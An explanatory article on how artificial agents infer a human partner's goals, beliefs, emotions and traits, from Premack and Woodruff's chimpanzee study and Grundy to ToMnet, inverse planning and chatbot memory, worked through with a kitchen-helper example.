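# How artificial agents model a human partner's mind: inferring goals, emotions and personality from behaviour, or being told

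## What it means for an agent to model a partner's mind

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, when a pedestrian looking at a phone steps off the kerb, a driver concludes that the pedestrian does not know the car is there, and brakes. An artificial agent that works with a person needs some version of this capacity, whether it is a kitchen robot or a chat assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to interpret and produce language. The person the agent works with or for is its partner. The agent's partner model is its stored representation of that person's inner states, including how uncertain it is about each one.

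Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe someone asking a personal assistant with access to their calendar and email to organise a busy week. The person states some of their preferences, and the assistant has to infer the rest from past interactions. It also has to separate lasting preferences from temporary constraints, which is hard because a refusal to meet before ten, for example, could be a settled habit or could last only until the school holidays end.

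### Where the idea comes from

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what another creature will do.

The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the bars, or behind a box. In one tape, the box was weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape at the end, gave Sarah two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on the tape with the cement blocks.

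Premack and Woodruff thought this result had three possible explanations. Sarah might have attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it, or put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. They suggested testing the last possibility by changing the actor. If Sarah's choices stay the same whoever is in the cage, she is picking only what she would do herself.

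An artificial agent that predicts its partner well may still not be modelling the partner's mind. It may have learned only that one step usually follows another, in which case its predictions will fail on an unfamiliar task. Or it may be projecting its own reasoning onto the partner. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, recommends that a machine with no evidence about a person start by using its own reasoning to simulate theirs. This is a sensible default at a first meeting but a poor one after several, because partners often know less than the agent or want something else.

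Psychologists later built a sharper test, in which a person's belief about the world is false. In the story that Wimmer and Perner devised in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children who are asked where Maxi will look should say the cupboard, but those who track only the chocolate will say the drawer. According to the study's abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly on both stories they saw, against 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that performance rose with age from below chance to above it, across countries and versions of the task. The youngest children score below chance because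 they tend to point to where the chocolate really is instead of guessing. A partner model that keeps a single record of the world, with no separate record of the partner's beliefs, will make the same mistake. Researchers now test language models with stories like Maxi's too.

Computer scientists came to the subject from a more practical direction, because their programs had to deal with people who differed from one another. They called the field user modelling, and the *Preface* to an early volume on it gives two possible dates for its start. One is 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began publishing on dialogue systems that reason about a speaker's intentions. The other is 1979, when Elaine Rich described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and recommended novels to suit a reader's personality.

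### The inner states, and how long they last

One example will illustrate the definitions and much else. A helper that can watch, fetch things and talk is in a kitchen with a cook. The cook may be making soup, an omelette or a salad, and has not said which. The helper's goal is to be useful before the meal is over. The table lists the states the helper might need to represent.

| Inner state | Meaning | An instance | How long it typically lasts |
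|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An outcome the partner is trying to bring about now | Getting dinner on the table | Minutes to hours for a task like this; it ends with success or giving up |
| Intention | A plan the partner has committed to as the way to a goal | Chopping everything before lighting the stove | No longer than the goal, often less |
| Value | A lasting standard by which the partner ranks outcomes across many situations | Not wasting food | Far longer than any one task |
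| Belief | Something the partner takes to be true, whether or not it is | Thinking there are eggs in the fridge | Until something corrects it |
| Capability | What the partner knows and is able to do | Knowing how to turn an omelette | Usually long; practice builds it and disuse erodes it |
| Emotion | A response to a particular event, in feeling, body and expression | Irritation at a burnt pan | Often minutes to hours |
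| Personality trait | A stable tendency to think, feel and act in certain ways | Being orderly, at the stove and at the office | Stable by definition, across years as well as settings |

Everyday psychology links most of these states. Wellman and colleagues describe people as having desires and relevant beliefs, acting intentionally because of them, and reacting emotionally to success or failure. One observation can therefore be evidence about several states at once. A cook who opens the fridge, stares and swears probably has a goal that requires something from the fridge, believed it was there, and is upset that it isn't.

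The differences between these related terms become clear when something changes. A cook who decides to boil the vegetables instead of frying them has dropped an intention but kept the goal of making dinner. If the cook then gives up and orders a pizza, that goal is gone too, though the cook may still hate waste.

*Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) offers a rule of thumb that the effort spent establishing a fact about a user should be roughly proportional to how long the fact will be useful. Some facts, such as a customer's current goal, are useful only briefly. In Rich's example, a customer asks the price of a ticket to New York and then asks when the next plane leaves. The clerk replies that the next plane is full but that there is room on one at 8:04. A literal answer, 6:53, would have been accurate but useless, because the customer's goal was to get to New York. The next day the same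 customer might ask the same question in order to meet somebody off a flight, and the clerk's guess about the goal would be wrong.

Emotions are the only state in the table with decent figures for how long they last. Lange (2023), in *Embedding Research on Emotion Duration in a Network Model*, recounts that studies found emotional episodes often last minutes or hours, although theorists had earlier held that they last a few seconds. Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014), in *Which emotions last longest and why*, asked 233 high school students to recall recent episodes of 27 emotions. The median duration was two hours for students who counted until the feeling first faded, and five hours for those who counted until they had fully recovered. Sadness lasted longest, and shame, surprise and fear were among the shortest. The numbers are rough because they rely on teenagers' recollections, but they are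 enough to show that an agent that notices irritation at breakfast should not assume the person is still irritated at dinner.

### Being told and working it out

An agent can learn about these states from direct reports or by inference from behaviour. A direct report is anything a partner says or writes about their own inner states, whether or not anyone asked. Inference from behaviour means working out inner states from actions, choices, expressions or language that the partner did not mean as a description of those states.

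Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, gives an early statement of the distinction between models that users explicitly construct themselves and models that the system abstracts from their behaviour. This was one of three dimensions along which she sorted user models. Her 1983 article repeats the distinction but adds that a system's designer can also specify the model. She may not have been the first to draw it, since the *Preface* mentions predecessors to both of its founding systems. The distinction remained in use, and Borgman and Plute, in *User Models for Information Systems*, list "stated vs. inferred" among the basic ways to classify user models.

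Rich also recognised that systems that infer must cope with wrong and conflicting conclusions, and that explicit statements avoid much of that trouble. She still preferred inference, because people dislike answering questions before they can start their task and cannot be relied on to describe themselves accurately. Her best example is the student, who cannot tell a teaching program which of his beliefs are mistaken.

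Her distinction is about who builds the model, though, which is slightly different from what kind of evidence goes into it. Grundy, for example, used both direct report and inference. It asked users for a few words that described them, then inferred the rest from stereotypes, which were clusters of traits that a word or a name could trigger. In Rich's sample session, a user called John Greene typed, among other things, "jewish". From this Grundy inferred liberal politics and an interest in religious questions, and it recommended a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. He declined it, and it took four questions to establish that the inference about religion was wrong and he had no interest in the relationship of man to God.

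Grundy is still worth studying for the records it kept about its users. Each entry held an attribute, a value, a confidence rating from 0 to 1000 and a justification. In one user's file, the gender "female" had a rating of 1000, based on a first name, while the nationality "USA" had 100 because it was the default for everybody. Mirsky and colleagues want agents built on language models to have a similar explicit representation, which records the evidence, uncertainty and history behind each interpretation of a person. Without one, the agent's inferences are hidden. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term "implicit personalization" for cases where a language model deduces a user's background from nuances in a prompt and adjusts its answer to fit. It cites work in which models attach cultural assumptions to names, as Grundy did with "John", although Grundy recorded its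 reason.

Current products combine what users tell them with what they infer. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* separates custom instructions, which the user supplies as direct guidance, from memory, which can draw on whatever develops across conversations. Memory can therefore involve report as well as inference. A companion page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, illustrates the use of past chats with a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The user stated the preference directly, so the only inference is from that preference to today's lunch.

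Speech is harder to classify, because the same words can report one state and be evidence of another. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, imagine a woman who asks an LLM to help with an email requesting sick leave. She has not described her job or how she gets on with her manager, but the model can plausibly infer both. In the version that illustrates their software, she mentions waking up with a fever again and adds that she can send a client handoff tonight. The software records these statements as observations, then infers with 78% confidence that she may feel work pressure while sick. She reported the fever but not the pressure, which she might deny.

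The test is whether the speaker meant the words to describe the state in question. Applying it itself requires some theory of mind. "I'm sick of this pan" is a report, while a snapped "Where's the lid?" counts as behaviour even though it is spoken. But "Oh, wonderful", said over a burnt pan, has the form of a report and means the opposite. According to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, children come to understand irony and sarcasm only at about six or seven, after their grasp of false belief has become stable.

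### Bayes' rule

Whichever route the evidence takes, it rarely settles the matter, and the agent needs a disciplined way to move from one degree of confidence to another. Cuzzolin describes the Bayesian approach as the mainstream one for handling uncertainty in theory of mind. It rests on a rule that fits on one line:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

The upright bar means "given". P(goal) is the prior, the probability the helper gives a goal before seeing the new evidence, perhaps based on what this cook made on earlier evenings. P(action | goal) is how likely the action would be if that were the goal. The helper multiplies the two for soup, omelette and salad, then divides each product by the sum of all three, which is P(action), so that the results add up to one. Each result is a posterior, the probability of that dish after the evidence, and the helper uses it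 as the prior when the cook next does something.

An action changes the helper's probabilities only if it is more likely under some hypotheses than others. Suppose the cook takes an onion from the rack. An onion fits soup very well, but it also goes into plenty of omelettes and salads, so the helper should shift its view only modestly. If two dishes made an action equally likely, seeing it would not change the odds between them, however carefully the helper watched.

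Bayes' rule works the same way whether the evidence is an action or a sentence. If the cook says "soup" instead of acting, P(says soup | goal) reflects how far to trust the cook's word, including the chance that the cook says soup and makes something else. The arithmetic is easy, but the agent also needs to know how people with a given goal tend to act and talk, which is harder and which Bayes' rule does not provide.

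### What counts as the right answer

Evaluating a partner model requires comparing its inferences with ground truth. For goals this is often simple, because an observer can see within the hour whether the cook has made soup. The check is imperfect, since cooks change their minds and a failed omelette looks much like intentional scrambled eggs, but it relies on observable events and does not require asking the cook. Beliefs and capabilities can be checked in a similar way. Maxi's going to the cupboard is evidence of where he believes the chocolate is, and whether a cook flips an omelette or drops it is evidence of skill. Values are harder to check, since a single choice may reflect price or tiredness, but many choices in different situations begin to show how a person ranks their values.

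Usually no later event confirms an inference about emotion or personality. Nothing that happens later in the evening proves that the cook was irritated rather than tired. The usual check is the person's own report, so inferences from behaviour are scored against what the person says. An agent that reads irritation from the cook's face can at best match the cook's report. If the agent is right and the cook is mistaken, the scoring counts that as an error.

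The cook's own account of their feelings can also be mistaken. *Measuring affect dynamics*, a paper on tracking feelings as they unfold in daily life, collects evidence that people who rate an emotional experience afterwards give too much weight to its last and most intense moments. Asking them at the time reduces this distortion but interrupts them. A partner's objection to an inference doesn't always show that the inference was wrong, either. When Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users evaluate 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations, one main source of discomfort was the sense that an inference misrepresented them. Some of those inferences were presumably wrong, but others may have been accurate and unwelcome, and the users' word cannot fully separate the two. So 90% accuracy at inferring goals can mean that the agent correctly predicted what people went on to do,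 while 90% accuracy at inferring emotions generally means that it agreed with what they said they felt.

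## Choosing what the partner model represents and in what form

The helper in the kitchen could try to track every state in the earlier table, but each one takes work, so the designer has to choose. A state is worth tracking if the helper would act differently depending on what it turned out to be. The cook's goal qualifies, because soup needs the big pot and an omelette needs the frying pan. A false belief that there are eggs left also qualifies, because the helper can correct it before the cook melts the butter. The cook's personality hardly matters over one evening, though it might matter to a helper that stays for years.

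Because the states last such different lengths of time, the designer should also decide in advance when the helper will drop or recheck each one.

Each extra fact the helper tracks about the cook multiplies the number of possibilities. Three possible dishes make three hypotheses. If the helper also tracks whether the cook believes there are eggs and whether the cook can turn an omelette, it has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Ten yes-or-no facts on top of the dish would make 3,072, and one evening of cooking doesn't provide enough evidence to tell those apart. A designer can cut the number by treating some facts as unrelated, but the helper will then miss real links between them. For example, a cook who can't turn an omelette is probably less likely to be planning one, and a helper that treats skill and goal as unrelated will miss that.

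### Belief-desire-intention records

The most readable form is a list of what the partner believes, wants and has decided to do. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software takes these categories from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguished intentions from desires by the commitment they involve. Programmers developed it to run an agent's own decisions, but the same kind of record can describe someone else. The cook's record might contain the belief that there are eggs in the fridge, the desires to eat by eight and to use up the vegetables, and the intention to make an omelette. Desires may conflict with each other, but the goals a BDI agent actively pursues must be consistent.

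The helper updates its model of the cook in response to events. When the cook opens the fridge and finds no eggs, the helper deletes the belief that there are eggs, works out that an omelette is now impossible, and deletes the intention to make one. Anyone can then check the record to see why the helper put the butter back.

A basic record cannot express uncertainty, so a helper that is 60% sure of the omelette must either record it as a fact or leave it out. Someone also has to write the library of possible plans beforehand, and the standard design cannot learn from the partner's past behaviour. Mirsky and colleagues note that specifying partner models in this way has historically taken a lot of engineering.

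### A probability for each goal

The helper can handle doubt by listing the possible goals and keeping a probability for each. Suppose earlier evenings suggest 50% for soup, 30% for an omelette and 20% for a salad. The cook then takes an onion from the rack. The helper thinks a cook would do this 60% of the time when making soup and 40% of the time when making either of the others. Bayes' rule gives:

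- soup: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- omelette: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- salad: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

The three products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that total gives 60%, 24% and 16%. One way to get the 60% and 40% used in the calculation is inverse planning, which works out what a sensible person with each goal would do.

This form fails when the real goal isn't on the list. If the cook is making pancakes and reaches for eggs, the helper will raise its probability for the omelette. The probabilities will still add up to 100%, so the helper can't tell from them that every option is wrong. Adding "something else" to the list helps a little, but the helper then has to guess how often people who are making something else reach for eggs.

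### Reward weights

A list of goals also contains nothing about why the cook prefers one dish to another. A reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the partner wants it, can fill that gap and can score dishes that nobody listed. It is often a weighted sum, for example:

reward = taste − 0.1 × minutes − 2 × portions wasted

Say soup scores 6 for taste, takes 40 minutes and uses up the ageing vegetables. If we subtract 0.1 points per minute and 2 points per portion of vegetables that rots, its reward is 6 − 4 − 0 = 2. An omelette scores 7 and takes 15 minutes, but two portions of vegetables will rot, so its reward is 7 − 1.5 − 4 = 1.5, and soup is the better choice. If the cook is in a hurry and the weight on minutes doubles, the reward for soup falls to −2 and the reward for the omelette falls to 0, so the omelette is better. The helper should store the temporary change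 in weight separately from the lasting weights, or tomorrow it will treat the cook as someone who always puts speed first.

To learn the weights, the helper can assign a probability to each possible set and, after every choice, raise the probability of the sets under which that choice would have been best. Several sets usually fit the choices equally well, which is a goal-inference problem. The form of the model also limits what the helper can learn. If the cook avoids omelettes because a guest is allergic to eggs, the three weights cannot represent that reason, and the helper will probably conclude that the cook cares even more about waste than it had thought. Mirsky and colleagues say an agent has to recognise when its representation cannot express what a person is trying to teach it.

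### Learned vectors and ToMnet

In the forms described so far, a designer chooses the categories, but in *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) let a neural network learn its own. Their system, ToMnet, predates today's assistants and modelled other programs rather than people, but it shows what a designer gains and loses by leaving the categories to training.

ToMnet watches agents move around an 11-by-11 grid containing walls and four coloured objects. It has three parts:

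- The character net reads the agent's past episodes, turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds the vectors together. The total represents what is stable about this agent.
- The mental state net reads the current episode so far, along with the character vector, and produces another vector for the agent's present state of mind.
- The prediction net takes both vectors and the current layout of the grid. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next move and for the object it will end up taking, and it estimates which squares the agent will visit.

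Training adjusts all three parts of ToMnet together until its predictions are good across many agents, and nobody specifies what the numbers in the vectors should mean. After training, the network's connection weights hold what agents generally do, which works as a prior, and the vectors hold what is particular to the current agent, which works as a posterior. ToMnet can therefore make predictions about a new agent without further training.

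In one set of tests, each agent had a favourite object, worth up to 1 point, and lost 0.01 points per step. In one version, a fifth of the agents lost 0.5 points per step instead, so they generally took the closest object. ToMnet could distinguish the two types after a single episode. If an agent had gone a long way to reach the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take a nearby one next time, whatever the colour.

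Rabinowitz's team then tried agents that were neural networks themselves. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of them and predicted the behaviour of 120 others without being told which type each was. It also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, those that followed the wall on their right and those that followed the wall on their left. The researchers noticed this only after adding a penalty that forced the vectors to carry less information. Before that, they found it hard to see any structure in the vectors.

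ToMnet was tested on false beliefs with a grid version of the Maxi's chocolate task. An agent had to visit a star before collecting its favourite object, and when it stepped on the star there was a one-in-ten chance that the four objects would swap places. The agent could see only the five-by-five square around itself, so it missed any swap more than two squares away and headed back to where the object had been. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including swaps the agent missed. It still predicted, for agents it had not encountered before, that a nearby swap would change their route and a distant one mostly would not. Its error was to predict that distant swaps would have some effect when they had none. Surprisingly, the same pattern appeared when ToMnet's training data contained no swaps.

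This is good evidence that ToMnet separated what was in its own input from what the agent could react to, but weaker evidence that it represented beliefs, because a network that had learned only that agents ignore distant events would make much the same predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues call ToMnet's understanding implicit and do not attribute it to any special feature of the architecture. To get explicit beliefs, they trained a version on the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were. The closest equivalent with a human partner is to ask the person what they believe. The researchers doubted that training on such reports would scale, because it requires access to what others believe.

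Another problem with using learned vectors in a kitchen is that the cook can't read or correct them. ToMnet also can't use a plain statement like "it's soup", because it learns from behaviour alone. Its predictions depend heavily on the agents it was trained on. In tests on agents that moved at random, it predicted best for the kind it had trained on, so a helper trained on professional chefs would start with poor expectations of a beginner. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists several successors, including ToMnet+, which infers social networks from interactions, and Trait-ToM, which stores an agent's character as temporary changes to the network's connections instead of as a vector, but the cook couldn't read what either of these learns.

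### Cuzzolin's definition

Cuzzolin proposes a formal definition of machine theory of mind, presented as the first, that has a similar division between the person and the moment. Two mappings make up its more elegant version:

f: classes of agents → models

m: environments → insights

Here f is the learning process. It takes a class of agents, which can be as broad as home cooks or as narrow as one person, and produces a model m. The model takes a description of the scene and returns "insights", such as what the person intends, feels or will do next. Given an open fridge with no eggs, a model of the cook might return "about to be annoyed". The process f changes as the observer gains experience. An earlier version in the same paper makes the model depend on both the agent and the environment. With the two separated, what the helper has learned about the cook should still be useful in someone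 else's kitchen.

Cuzzolin's definition leaves open whether the insights are vectors, sets or probability distributions, so it doesn't help in choosing a form. On its own, it would also admit a model that gives the same answer for every scene. The eight principles that come before it set the main requirements, including that a model should keep learning from experience, look for evidence that resolves ambiguities and represent its uncertainty. Cuzzolin finds that most existing work falls short of these principles, especially on continual learning.

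### What the partner thinks the agent thinks

Another principle is that a machine should handle higher-order theory of mind, meaning beliefs about beliefs. Suppose the cook pushes some carrots towards the helper's end of the counter. This is probably a request to chop them if the cook thinks the helper knows about the soup, but otherwise the cook may only be clearing space. The helper can't tell which without estimating what the cook thinks the helper knows.

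The interactive POMDP represents this formally. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that acts without seeing everything. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result. The interactive version adds the partner to the state. Each hypothesis pairs a state of the kitchen with a possible cook, who has their own beliefs, including beliefs about the helper. When the real cook acts, the helper works out what each possible cook would have done and shifts probability towards those whose actions match. It must also update each possible cook's beliefs based on what that cook has just seen.

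Each layer adds computation. If the helper considers 12 possible cooks and each of them considers 12 possible helpers, there are 144 pairs, and a further layer makes 1,728 combinations. The nesting has to stop somewhere, usually at someone who doesn't think about other minds, and a bad guess about that person affects every layer built on it. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that learned approximations may reduce the computation. According to Cuzzolin, higher-order reasoning is especially useful in negotiations where people have incomplete information. A cook and a helper who want the same dinner can probably manage with one extra layer.

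### The profiles that assistants keep

Current assistants keep much of what they remember about a user as ordinary written notes. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories, which relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, reports that these notes tended to go out of date, so ChatGPT might still treat the user as being in Singapore after the trip had ended. In April 2025 the company added a background process, "dreaming", that draws memories from past chats without being asked. The 2026 version also updates memories as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went.

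Claude and Gemini also combine notes that users request with information from past chats. The table compares the three using the developers' documentation, including Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The information on Gemini's memory summary comes instead from a November 2026 Tom's Guide article, *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*.

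| Assistant | Saved at the user's request | Drawn from conversations and other sources | What the user can see and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, although ChatGPT can add to these itself | Details from past chats, files and connected apps | A summary that may leave things out, with a box for corrections; saved memories to delete or, where available, edit |
| Claude | Whatever the user tells it to remember | Topics that Claude saves on its own during a chat | A list of topics, each a short file to read, edit or delete |
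| Gemini | Entries typed into the settings or requested in a chat | Past chats and connected apps such as Gmail and Google Photos | Saved entries to edit or delete; a summary of what Gemini remembers, which the user can change |

A preference the user mentions in passing, like the Thai food in the earlier example, is a direct report even if the assistant saved it without being asked. But a note that someone likes quiet restaurants could be a report or the assistant's guess. Google's product for businesses comes closer to distinguishing the two. According to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, users enter their name, role and industry in a profile, while the system infers their location and preferred style.

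Correcting what an assistant remembers doesn't always remove the information everywhere it is stored. OpenAI says the "Don't mention this again" option in ChatGPT makes future references less likely but leaves the original source in place. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. Google says that users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app have to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the information.

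Developers also decide what to leave out. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health or religion. Users can change this setting, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of Claude remembering a gluten allergy when suggesting recipes. A user who keeps the default may have to mention the allergy again in each new chat.

The notes have become more useful. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, preference-following from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. As the company describes them, these tests check whether ChatGPT makes proper use of what a user has told it, not whether its guesses about the user are right. Google's *Gemini introduces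 Personal Intelligence* warns of "over-personalization", where the model connects unrelated topics. For example, a cook who once asked for soup recipes for a sick child might keep getting soup recipes.

### Records an agent can revise

The help pages for ChatGPT and Claude don't mention confidence ratings for individual memories. The explicit records that Mirsky and colleagues want would show uncertainty as well as evidence and history. Their paper is part of a 2026 report by the research community around the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Mirsky and colleagues worry that an agent built on a language model can give a plausible account of what someone intends without keeping that account consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives.

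One proposal is to divide the work between a language model and a separate, structured record. The language model uses the conversation and the agent's observations to suggest interpretations. The record holds the partner's beliefs, goals, intentions and commitments, and the agent bases its decisions on it. This revives belief-desire-intention (BDI) records but lets them represent uncertainty. The language model can supply much of the knowledge that programmers used to write by hand, although someone still has to check it. The proposal is a research direction, and whether such records improve joint work still needs to be tested.

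In the kitchen, a few entries might look like this:

| Content | Source | Confidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook is making soup tonight | Inferred: took an onion from the rack | 60% (omelette 24%, salad 16%) | 4 March, 18:10 |
| The cook believes there are eggs in the fridge | Inferred: hasn't opened the fridge since a housemate used the last ones | 80% | 4 March, 18:05 |
| The cook dislikes wasting food | Told: said so, unasked, while clearing out the fridge | 90% | 11 January |

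Grundy's records were similar, apart from the date. The date lets the helper delete the soup entry tomorrow and keep the one about waste.

The 60% confidence figure comes from the earlier calculation and is only as reliable as the numbers that went into it. The 90% may mean very little if a language model simply wrote it down, because stating a confidence level and telling right judgements from wrong ones are different skills. When the cook announces that it's too hot for soup, the helper should mark the soup entry as overruled and keep it. If the helper later finds a dozen overruled entries that were all based on an onion, it can treat onions as weaker evidence.

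## Inferring goals and values from behaviour

In the onion example, the helper already had, for each dish, the probability that the cook would take the onion. Inverse planning can provide such probabilities without watching hundreds of cooks. It starts from what somebody did and works out which goals would have made that action sensible, whereas ordinary planning starts from a goal and works out what to do.

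### A trip to the fridge

Take the helper's first evening with the cook, when it has no history to go on and gives soup, an omelette and a salad one third each. The cook can start at the fridge or at the cupboard. The helper's calculation has four stages:

1. It lists the goals it will consider, here the three dishes.
2. It works out how good each action is under each goal. In this kitchen the measure is walking. Soup takes 6 steps in total if the cook starts at the fridge and 4 if the cook starts at the cupboard. An omelette takes 4 or 6, and a salad 4 or 5. Walking is a cost, so the value Q(a, g) of action a under goal g is the number of steps with a minus sign in front.
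3. It turns these values into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule, P(a | g) ∝ exp(β Q(a, g)). The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", exp(x) is 2.718 to the power x, and β (beta) sets how reliably the cook picks the better option. With β = 1, every extra step makes an option 2.7 times less likely. For an omelette, exp(−4) is 0.0183 and exp(−6) is 0.0025, so the probability of starting at the fridge is 0.0183 / (0.0183 + 0.0025) = 0.88.
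4. Once the cook moves, it updates with Bayes' rule.

The cook goes to the fridge.

| Goal | Steps, fridge first | Steps, cupboard first | P(fridge given goal) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 6 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Omelette | 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Salad | 4 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

Because the priors are equal, each posterior is the probability of going to the fridge in that row divided by the total for all three rows, 1.73. The helper can leave the big pot where it is, but it can't yet tell whether to get out the frying pan. If it had started from the 50%, 30% and 20% in the onion example, the same trip would have given 13% for soup, 56% for the omelette and 31% for the salad.

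### How careful is the cook?

The value β = 1 was a guess, and the answer depends on it.

| β | Soup | Omelette | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

At β = 0, the helper assumes the cook moves at random, so the trip is no evidence of the cook's goal. At β = 3, the helper assumes the cook almost never takes the longer route, so it gives soup a probability of about 1 in 800. If the cook is making soup and was just absent-minded, the helper will need a lot more evidence before it considers soup likely.

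No value of β makes the omelette more than about 1.2 times as likely as the salad, because the fridge is the better place to start for both. To tell the two apart, the helper has to see something else, such as a hand reaching for the eggs.

A designer can estimate β from evenings when the helper found out afterwards what the cook was making. The value of β depends on the units of Q, so a helper that counted seconds instead of steps would need a different β for the same cook. The Boltzmann rule also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which seems right for most people. But it treats each mistake as unrelated to the one before, which is often wrong.

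### Desires and beliefs together

Suppose a cook opens the fridge, looks inside and then walks to the cupboard where the soup is kept. If the cook had wanted soup all along, the trip to the fridge would have been a needless detour. More likely, the cook wanted an omelette and thought there were eggs in the fridge. A helper has to infer this goal and belief together, because neither explains the detour alone.

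In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reason like this. Their animations show a hungry student on a campus with three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, and only two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, even though the Mexican truck never appears on the screen. They also judged that he had expected to find it in the far spot.

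The model in the study treats the student as a POMDP agent, the kind that acts without seeing everything. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs to match, and heads for what he wants at a small cost per step. For a single action the calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

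A percept is what the student sees. The right-hand side is easiest to read from right to left. In that order, its terms cover how likely each combination of trucks, tastes and expectations was beforehand, what the student would have seen, what he would have concluded from it, and what he would then have done. The Boltzmann rule links his beliefs and desires to his actions. Probability shifts towards the combinations that lead to the path he took and away from the rest.

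In one experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In another, 176 people had to work out where the food carts were from the movements of a customer whose preferences they knew. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgements and the predictions of four models on scenarios not used to fit the models.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the unseen carts are |
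|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that assumes the student knows where every truck is can't explain the walk around the building, because such a student can't be mistaken. If walking took no effort, a detour would reveal hardly anything, and the helper in the kitchen would have learned nothing about dinner from the trip to the fridge.

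The movement cues are more of a challenge to the full model, because they predicted people's judgements about beliefs just as well. But they did worst on desires, and Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights for the first experiment and another 48 for the second. The full model needed only a value for β, which was 2.5 and 1.5 respectively.

These correlations are with people's judgments about a moving triangle that had no real desires, so they are good evidence that people infer mental states by something like inverse planning, but not that the inferences are correct. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the path made no sense for a rational agent, so the fit covers only sensible behaviour. They suggest that people may assume rationality even where others lack it, but that people probably do plan well when moving through space towards something like food. If so, the method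 would work better for a helper in a kitchen than for one watching someone choose a pension.

### From goals to values

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to reward functions. It infers the reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and finds the behaviour that earns the most of it. An agent that knows the reward can do things an imitator can't, such as working in an unfamiliar kitchen or improving on what the person did.

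The reward function from earlier, taste − 0.1 × minutes − 2 × portions wasted, gave soup 2 points and the omelette 1.5. The helper can test whether the cook cares about waste by comparing this function with one that leaves out the last term, which still gives soup 2 points but gives the omelette 5.5. Suppose the cook then chooses soup over the omelette. With β = 1, a cook who minds waste would do this 62% of the time, and a cook who doesn't would do it 3% of the time. If the helper started at even odds, it now assigns a 96% probability to the cook minding waste. Seeing the same choice again would raise that above 99%.

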